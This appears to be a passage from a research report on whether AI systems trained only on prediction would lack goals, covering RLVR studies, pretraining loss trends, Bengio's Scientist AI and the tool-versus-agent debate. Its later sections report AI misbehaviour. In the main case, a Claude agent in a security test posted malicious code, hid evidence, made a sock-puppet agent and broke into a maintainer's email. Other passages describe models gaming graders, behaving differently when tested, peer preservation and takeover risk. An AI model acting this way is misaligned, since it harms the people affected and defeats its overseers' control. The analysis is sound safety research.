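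Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts each, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its RLVR counterpart. The base models could already solve nearly every problem that the RLVR models could. By contrast, models distilled from a stronger teacher solved problems that their base models could not.

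Lucky guesses explain some of the base models' success on mathematics. When an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on a sample of hard problems and found at least one sound solution to almost all of them. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

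*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. However, the starting model's makers had distilled it from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with rewards. The experiment therefore measures what further reinforcement learning adds to a model that had already inherited some of the effects of such training, rather than to a pure base model.

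Zero successes in a few hundred attempts also don't rule out a small chance of success. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the chance for each step rises to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. We can describe this change as greater reliability at steps the model already knew or as a new ability to solve the problem, and both descriptions fit the numbers. The second matters more for premise 5, because making 10²⁰ attempts is impractical.

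Search might close this gap without rewards in training. If a program could check each step immediately, the model with a 10% chance per step would need about ten tries for each, or 200 for all 20 steps. Formal proofs come close to this because software can reject an invalid step at once. But the software can't determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof, and most other work has no checker even for validity.

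### How much of the ability is imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still get far more of their ability from imitation than from RLVR, though he accepts that RLVR matters. He counts both pretraining on text and further training on expert examples as imitation.

One of his arguments counts information. Since a whole attempt may earn a single bit, RLVR might supply only about 0.01% of the information in training even if it took half of the computing power. Another way of counting asks how much each kind of training narrows down the possible outputs. Suppose random text would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a base model solves it one time in a thousand, and RLVR raises this to 90%. Imitation then contributes about 322 bits of selection,

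$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx 322, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}}\approx 10,$$

and RLVR about 10.

Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. The reward depends on the answer, not on whether the reasoning is readable, so enough reinforcement learning should make the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Models' reasoning has become odd in places but is still mostly legible, which Byrnes takes as a sign that RLVR has not transformed the models. He cites interpretability research, some by DeepMind's Neel Nanda, which suggests that models learn from text how to backtrack, recheck an assumption or switch strategy, and that RLVR mainly teaches them when to use each skill. He acknowledges that most of these studies used older and smaller models than the best current ones.

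His commenters' main objection is that a few bits can matter more than all the rest. Storing the name of a bakery's speciality doesn't help a model reason, whereas a complete reinforcement learning program can be written in about 500 lines of code. One commenter asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their training compute on a method from which models learn so little. A likely answer is that prediction has diminishing returns. On a typical estimate, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss that training could still remove, so the next unit of compute may improve a model as much through reinforcement learning as through prediction.

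Readable reasoning is also weak evidence, because mathematicians write new ideas in familiar words and a model could do the same. Byrnes replies that a research mathematician's notes would be incomprehensible to her teenage self, and that RLVR has not changed language models nearly that much. He contrasts RLVR with AlphaZero, which developed its own knowledge of chess and Go in days.

Counting the bits that each kind of training supplies doesn't show how much ability would remain if developers left one of them out. In Byrnes's example, success falls from 90% to one in a thousand without RLVR and to zero without imitation, so a developer needs both, whichever supplies more bits. Byrnes agrees that a company could get the effect of RLVR purely by imitating a model that already has it, but notes that nobody can advance the state of the art this way.

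### When there is nobody left to copy

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, models are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data. Developers have already used most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. New theorems and technologies lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing text doesn't contain them. Experience has no such limit, because a better agent produces better data to learn from.

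AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, is an example of learning from consequences. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then used reinforcement learning to produce 100 million more, with software to check them. It later reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each would have repeated the errors of its time. People corrected those errors by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton think machines will need to do the same.

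Silver and Sutton's argument is persuasive about imitation of people, but supervised prediction can also learn from measurements of the world. Newton's mechanics gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers had recorded the discrepancy decades before Einstein explained it. A network trained on their measurements would not have inherited Newton's error. The argument is strongest where the missing data are results of actions, such as whether an untested drug works. Someone has to run that experiment, but a person could do it and the model could then be trained on the results.

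Developers can also get more out of human text now. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better selection and filtering of text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple choice, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that the amount of useful text depends partly on how well people process it.

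### Progress in prediction itself

Outsiders could only guess how fast the large companies were improving at prediction until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the various methods of building modern AI are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. OpenAI measures its base models by their loss on a fixed set of its own code that they did not train on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for one of the newest models, according to KIberblick's German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). From GPT-3.5 to the newer model, a typical probability for the correct next token thus rose from about 37% to about 47%.

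In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR calculate that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Prediction is therefore still improving, whatever is happening to the supply of human text.

Explanations of the bend differ. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, both the slow years and the present speed are unusual. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Newer models also trained on more code, which would help on a test consisting of code. The machine learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would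 like to see the same losses plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

The loss measures only the base model, so it misses whatever training with rewards adds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives this as one of his main reservations about relying on the loss. The table gives figures from his reply to Pachocki, as listed in a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score combines results from many tests.

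| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted better than either but scored 12 points below o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so better prediction seems to have helped too. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

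Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but according to Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated*, heavier reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of two other changes, written reasoning and more computing power at the time of use. Scores began to rise faster around the same time. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed the acceleration. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such restrictions, which may be why.

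The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The single speed-up at each company would make sense if it came when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, though what Anthropic changed in 2025 is inferred here.

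Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much everything outside prediction contributes to the capability gains of openly available models. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured their base models' loss on recent text, a measure of how well they predict it. Ivanov then fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from that loss and its release date. Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The result was about the same for code as for web text, which makes OpenAI's choice of test less of a concern.

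Besides the effect of rewards, the 6.9 points include whatever else improved after the base model was finished, such as better worked examples, longer reasoning and distillation from stronger models, so they don't show that rewards supply half of the progress. The largest companies' models may also behave differently. At OpenAI, prediction and overall ability have improved at quite different rates. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, but two broad indices of ability show no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish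 news report, says METR's researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from differences in how well models use longer outputs, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI going beyond what people had written down. By 2026, language models had resolved questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. These included the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. The answers were not in the models' training data, so a system that begins by imitating people can get past them.

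They give much less evidence about which part of the training was responsible. Pachocki connects them with prediction. KIberblick reports that solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single company chat thread soon after OpenAI moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. This suggests that the better base model mattered, since reinforcement learning on earlier base models had not produced such a run of solutions. But the company may also have improved its reinforcement learning in the same period, which the base model's loss doesn't measure.

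Mathematics is also the subject best suited to training with rewards, because software can check formal proofs and often numerical answers. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Raschka instead describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it, and the proofs are consistent with either account.

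Byrnes sees signs of imitation in what the models wrote. Mathematicians could quickly follow the solution to the unit distance problem using concepts they already had, as one would expect if the model had learned human mathematics and recombined it. A chess player of 1900, by contrast, would have had to learn new theory to understand AlphaZero. As Byrnes understands it, the developers did not release the model's reasoning for some other results, including the one on the Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians were still puzzled about how the model reached them.

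Someone with access to the base model behind one of these proofs could test this directly by giving it thousands of attempts at the same problem, without any reward training, and checking each attempt with a proof checker. One of Byrnes's commenters asked whether anyone had tried this with a 2026 base model on programming tasks or recent competition mathematics. If an attempt succeeded, it would show that prediction and search were enough, at least where a checker exists. If the base model failed, a developer who wanted such proofs without using rewards would have to use a better predictor or copy a model that had already learned from rewards.

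## Whether training without reward gives a system without goals

Premise 5 assumes that a broadly capable system trained only on prediction, with no rewards at any stage, would lack reward-seeking agency, so people could use its intelligence without worrying about its goals. Safety researchers have defended versions of this idea since at least 2012. Critics have looked for ways goals could arise without rewards.

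### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the idea forward in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, is Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays them, and the driver can ignore them. Under his definitions, which *Tools versus agents* quotes, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains the result to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If asked how to prevent human suffering, a tool might list killing everyone as one option and curing all diseases as another, and the person would choose.

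Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from taking it in almost any software, and that people should therefore expect advanced AI to be a tool by default. But a tool, as he defined it, still searches for the best action, and much of the later dispute is about that search.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers had modelled superintelligence on an idealised human decision maker, a single mind pursuing a single set of goals. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Many separate systems would each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and together they could do whatever people wanted done. Developing new services would be another such job, so AI research could speed up without any one system improving itself. AlphaFold is a good example of such a service. However, the proposal allows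 a service to be trained with rewards, as long as its job is bounded. It therefore supports the hope that people can have superhuman abilities without a dangerous agent, but not the claim that prediction alone could supply those abilities.

### How to train a Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal for a system that only predicts is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio now leads research on it at LawZero, a non-profit. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the approach reduces the problem of safety to that of training a system to be honest.

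The Predictor, the core of a Scientist AI, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, whereas a language model learns to predict what people would write next. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Predictor would be trained. First, a program would rewrite the data, a step the paper calls contextualisation. It would enter measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer code as facts, and everything else as a record that a certain person wrote certain words at a certain time. The Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether those words are true.

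This would change what a model learns from a web forum where nine out of ten replies repeat the same medical mistake. A language model learns to give the mistake a probability of 90%. For the Predictor, the replies are facts about what ten people wrote. Suppose it starts with even odds that the popular claim is true. People copy one another, so the replies might be only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the data also contain a clinical trial whose result is twenty times as likely if the claim is false, the odds become

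$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}=1\times 2\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{10},$$

which is a probability of about 9%. This way of updating a starting belief on evidence is Bayesian inference, and training pushes the Predictor towards the answer that it gives. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that would help to account for the evidence, such as "these people all read the same website", and the Predictor estimates the probability of those too.

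The other main requirement is that training must be "consequence-invariant". The loss may depend only on the fixed dataset and the starting beliefs, never on what happened after someone used a prediction. This is the test that separates supervised prediction from reinforcement learning, except that it also forbids developers from choosing between versions of a model based on what happened after release.

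Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of listed harms. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. In a summary, the interviewer Rob Wiblin says that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that training a full-scale system from scratch would be expensive.

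### Why its designers expect no goals

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a combination of available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. It proposes restricting a system's actions and goals while making it as intelligent as possible. Contextualisation is meant to stop the Predictor from picking up goals by imitating people, and consequence-invariance is meant to stop it from picking them up through rewards.

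Training might still produce a Predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because doing serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. The Predictor would have to understate the danger again and again, in ways that fitted together. They express the argument as a bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

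All the Predictors that random starting values could produce can be grouped by how well they fit the data. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from how the two quantities are defined, so the argument depends on how large they are, and nobody has measured them. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. But so do networks that forecast the weather well, and training finds those because they have low loss. The question is therefore whether reducing the loss also pushes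 networks towards having goals. A network may need to plan in order to predict people, just as it may need to judge positions in order to predict a strong chess player. If planning lowers the loss, training will favour networks that can do it. A network that can plan will not necessarily scheme, but it is closer to scheming than a random network is.

Bengio and colleagues say that their result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs that the Explainer cannot put into words. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the proposal to run into the same alignment failures as agents. A commenter on the 2025 paper objected more specifically that several accounts of the world may fit the data equally well, and that a superintelligent system could pick the one whose answers suited it without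 anyone noticing.

Another commenter made a weaker argument for the approach, but one that is easier to accept. The commenter argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes, the longer those outcomes take to arrive, and the more of the world lies between the model and the result. Training a system for years on a company's share price would be the extreme case. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is much milder, and prediction from a fixed file is milder still. This gives developers a reason to prefer prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that a predictor has no goals.

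### Search around a predictor

Biologists already use a structure predictor as part of a search. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that designs small proteins to attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. It starts with a random sequence, and AlphaFold 2 predicts how the protein would sit against the target. BindCraft scores this prediction, largely on AlphaFold's confidence and the contact between the two molecules. It then works out how changing each amino acid would affect the score, adjusts the sequence and repeats. Other programs later redesign the parts that don't touch the target and filter out weak candidates.

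BindCraft in effect runs AlphaFold's training the other way round. Training holds a sequence x and its measured structure y fixed and adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to lower a loss L. BindCraft holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise a score S:

$$\min_\theta\, L(f_\theta(x),y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x\, S(f_\theta(x)).$$

A protein of 80 amino acids has 20⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁴. Even so, an average of about 46% of the designs tested in the laboratory attached to their target, with rates ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target. With earlier methods, researchers often had to screen thousands of designs to find one that worked.

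The failures show a general problem with using a predictor to search for designs: the search also finds the predictor's mistakes. Suppose one sequence in 10,000 binds, and the predictor correctly labels every binder but also mislabels one in 1,000 of the other sequences as binders. It is right 99.9% of the time, but out of 10,000 sequences it selects one real binder and about ten false ones, so roughly ten out of eleven selected designs would fail.

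When BindCraft gives a bad protein design a good score, the result is only a failed experiment. BindCraft can only output a string of amino acids, its score concerns one pair of molecules, and a person decides whether to make the protein. Someone could use the same search to design a toxin, but the goal would then be that person's.

A general version would search over plans a and score each by a general predictor's estimate Q that the plan reaches some goal:

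$$\max_a\, Q(\text{goal}\mid a).$$

A plan can include emails, payments and computer code. If a plan is more likely to succeed when its overseers misunderstand it, it gets a higher score, even though the predictor has no goals and does not misreport its estimates. Mistakes also become more harmful, because testing a plan means carrying it out. Together, the predictor and the search choose actions for their expected effects across varied situations, which meets this report's definition of agency, although no part of the system ever received a reward.

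Bengio's team warns in the 2025 paper that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal and telling it what happened after each step. According to Wiblin's summary, one of Bengio's longer-term aims is to use the system as an agent, and the design relies on the guardrail to make such uses safe. But the guardrail then has the same problem as AlphaFold in BindCraft. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and the search proposes 100,000 harmful plans, about 100 get through.

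### Predicting people who have goals

A model of human text has to predict what people with goals do next. If a novel describes an embezzler whose accountant has become suspicious, a good prediction of the next page contains a plausible attempt to hide the theft. If a program then carries out whatever the model predicts the character will do and adds the result to the text, the predictions become actions and the system pursues the embezzler's goal. One critic of the 2025 paper made this point with a model that rates chess moves, arguing that it counts as a classifier or a player depending on whether someone uses its outputs as moves.

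The essayist Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the danger of a tool AI planning internally had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to imitate an agent well from training on text alone.

Bengio and colleagues suspect that models pick up human drives such as self-preservation in this way. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the idea to "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. That behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the user's goal, but models could have learned it from human writing, where people's loyalty to their own kind appears throughout. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm in commercial models, which were also trained with rewards. Testing base models in the same situations would help to separate the two causes.

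Goals learned in this way vary with the text. The same model can write as a conscientious nurse on one page and a swindler on the next, so it need not pursue one aim everywhere. The 2025 paper argues that even ordinary human self-interest could still be dangerous in software, which can run as many copies at once and exchange information far faster than people do.

AlphaFold and the weather models avoid the problem because their training data contain no human behaviour to imitate. But developers who want broad ability can hardly leave out human writing, because it records much of what people know. Contextualisation is an attempt to train a system on that writing without teaching it to act like the people who wrote it.

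### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero illustrates another route with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's result correctly. The player could predict a defeat and then play badly. A forecaster that people trust may also be able to make its predictions come true, even without taking part in the events directly.

Suppose a bank is in trouble and its depositors act on a respected forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of failure below 30%, they leave their money in, and the bank fails 10% of the time. If the forecast is 30% or higher, they withdraw it, and the bank fails 99% of the time.

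| Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.250 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.010 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 99% chance that the bank will fail are both accurate once published. But the 99% forecast has only about a ninth of the expected error, because publishing it makes the bank's failure nearly certain.

Training on old records does not favour forecasts that start bank runs, since the model's predictions cannot affect banks that have already failed or survived. The danger arises if a company releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best record. The company would then tend to keep a version that starts bank runs, although nobody intended this and no version needs to have a bank run as its goal.

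Consequence-invariance rules out that kind of selection because developers may compare versions only by how well they fit the fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues also have the Predictor estimate what would happen if the program published each possible forecast. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, a written rule that people can inspect determines which one is published. The choice still affects the world, but the people who wrote the rule are responsible for it.

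Sometimes no published forecast would be accurate. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a road is 80%, but falls to 20% if the published forecast is 50% or more, because drivers then avoid the road. Any published forecast will be off by at least 30 percentage points, and the proposed program would give one with roughly the smallest possible error. The 2025 paper suggests instead asking what would happen in a world without the forecaster. That removes the feedback, but the answer is of limited use to a driver when everyone else has seen the forecast.

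Some feedback remains even under these rules, because what happens after one Predictor's release can enter the dataset for the next.

### Whether hard plans are dangerous in themselves

Yudkowsky has argued that the danger comes from finding a plan, whoever or whatever does it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* explains his side of a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. It considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nearly all plans fail. Most of those that work involve gathering money, equipment and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gathering them would harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan can violate them in countless ways. This is true before anyone chooses a plan or acts on it, so a system that only prints a plan could still print a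 very harmful one. People could check each plan, but they might not recognise the harmful ones and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

In the comments, Ngo replied that the same reasoning could apply to beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He accepted it for taking over the galaxy. Yudkowsky therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. A person would need a great deal of agency to cure cancer, but evolution shaped people to be agents and made them rather poor at abstract thought. A machine with much less agency might still do better than people can.

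Some commenters answered that an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous even when playing chess, since it could drug its opponent. Ngo agreed but thought this was irrelevant to his question, which was how much agency the first system able to do a task would have. Others suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the outside world. For example, a system that builds a company in a competitive industry has to outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that is close to being able to outwit people in general.

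Protein design partly supports Ngo. Working designs are extremely rare among 10¹⁰⁴ sequences, yet BindCraft finds them, and they aren't aimed at harming anyone. A hard search through an enormous space is therefore not dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky's argument requires the space to include actions that affect people, and neither AlphaFold nor a weather model searches such a space. These systems are counterexamples to the claim that all difficult intellectual work requires dangerous planning, but not to the claim about plans in the wider world. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, apply the latter claim to systems that substantially surpass people at everything, which they consider very likely to be goal-oriented.

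### Why users might turn tools into agents

Even if a powerful tool is safe, people may let it act without human approval, and Gwern gives an economic reason why. Suppose a trading program needs a person's approval, which takes up half the time of each decision. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can run at most twice as fast as it does now. Competitors who remove the person don't have this limit. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Within about a decade, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided the games.

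Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest harmful dose of a chemical among 1,024 levels. A list of tests fixed in advance would have to include nearly all the levels. If the laboratory instead chooses each test based on the last result, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool.

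Gwern concludes more from the argument about intelligence than it supports. A simple rule can pick the next dose without any wider aim, and the 2025 paper argues that a Scientist AI's probabilities are enough to design good experiments. The argument also doesn't show that the best agent is much better than the best tool. The economic argument is stronger because some users will want an agent that saves time or wages, even if a tool is just as intelligent.

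The strength of that pressure depends partly on how much people would give up by using only tools. Supporters of narrow systems point out that AlphaFold has already advanced biology while causing few of the problems associated with language models. They conclude that governments and companies could speed up the development of such systems and slow down that of general ones. Sceptics reply that better predictions remove only one obstacle to medical progress. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. The sceptics think that agents able to do most kinds of work would bring far more progress, and that the abilities that make these agents useful also make them risky.

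Gwern's arithmetic also applies to this dispute. If designing a drug takes one year out of ten and trials and manufacturing take the rest, a perfect design program saves only that year. But a program that accurately predicted which drugs would fail in trials could save many of the other years too, and it would still be a predictor. The sceptics are right that narrow predictors can't deliver everything general agents could, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference.

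### What the good behaviour of today's assistants shows

Today's AI assistants are mostly helpful and considerate. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one of the main disagreements between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil was over how much we can infer from this behavior about systems far more capable than people.

Byrnes thinks we can infer very little about whether a system has goals from the fact that it was trained without reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI choosing actions at random could never run an innovative company for years, so something has to explain how a capable AI finds the right actions. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. The AI might copy what skilled people would do, or it might want certain results and search for actions that bring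 them about, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks assistants get nearly all their ability from copying people, who are mostly not ruthless. Systems that search for results, he argues, are ruthless by default because they look for loopholes, such as treating a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to need consequentialism, whether it develops from language models or another design. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humanity invented writing, science and industry without anyone supplying the answers, and he doubts that today's models could do anything similar. What they had learned from human text would matter less over the centuries, and they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only consequentialism could do this reliably for so long.

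One commenter answered that people in the box would also pursue results, but with human social instincts, so a good enough imitation of how people invent things might invent things without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning process well enough to apply it to subjects missing from their data. The disagreement is partly factual, since better models may turn out to imitate that process too.

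Byrnes's two explanations don't cover AlphaFold, which surpassed the experts without copying them or having goals. This doesn't contradict him, because he is writing about systems that act. But it shows that whether a system trained without reward has goals depends on where its superhuman ability comes from.

If superhuman performance comes from richer data about nature, the assistants' behaviour is almost no guide to a pure predictor, which has no conduct of its own. The predictor's accuracy and what people build around it matter instead. Developers might also give an assistant much more experimental data while it continues to learn how to behave from human text. It would then probably treat people much as before, because the new data would change what it knew about the world more than how it treated people. It would also keep any human faults it had copied and have more power to act on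 them.

The inference is much weaker if the ability comes from rewarded outcomes, because that training directly changes how the system behaves. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that a takeover would mean AI systems pursuing their own goals were in charge and nobody could stop them. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, the lectures' host, argued that training gives models an incentive to get a high score, which is not the same as wanting to help, and that models learn to game the grading as they grow more complex.

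Christiano's example was a Claude agent the UK AI Security Institute tested earlier in the year. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

The incident shows that good behaviour in conversation doesn't always carry over to a hard task, but it doesn't show that rewards caused the bad behaviour. People also invent supporters online, so the agent could have learned the trick from human text. The comparison of o3 snapshots by Højmark and colleagues is better evidence, because the snapshots came from different stages of one model's reward training and the later one showed more reward-seeking.

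Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. Christiano said that models already recognise tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose a model that cares about people passes a test 99.9% of the time, and one that only wants approval passes 99% of the time. For someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass should raise the probability that the model cares about people from 50% to only 50.2%.

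Developers can improve their graders and remove the loopholes they find. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected this to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought that no single current method had more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. These are one expert's judgements. Researchers could get more direct evidence by saving copies of a model throughout its reward training and giving each copy long tasks that it can't distinguish from real work. If the later copies were more capable but treated people no worse, that would be a better reason for confidence than good behaviour from an assistant that still largely imitates its human examples.
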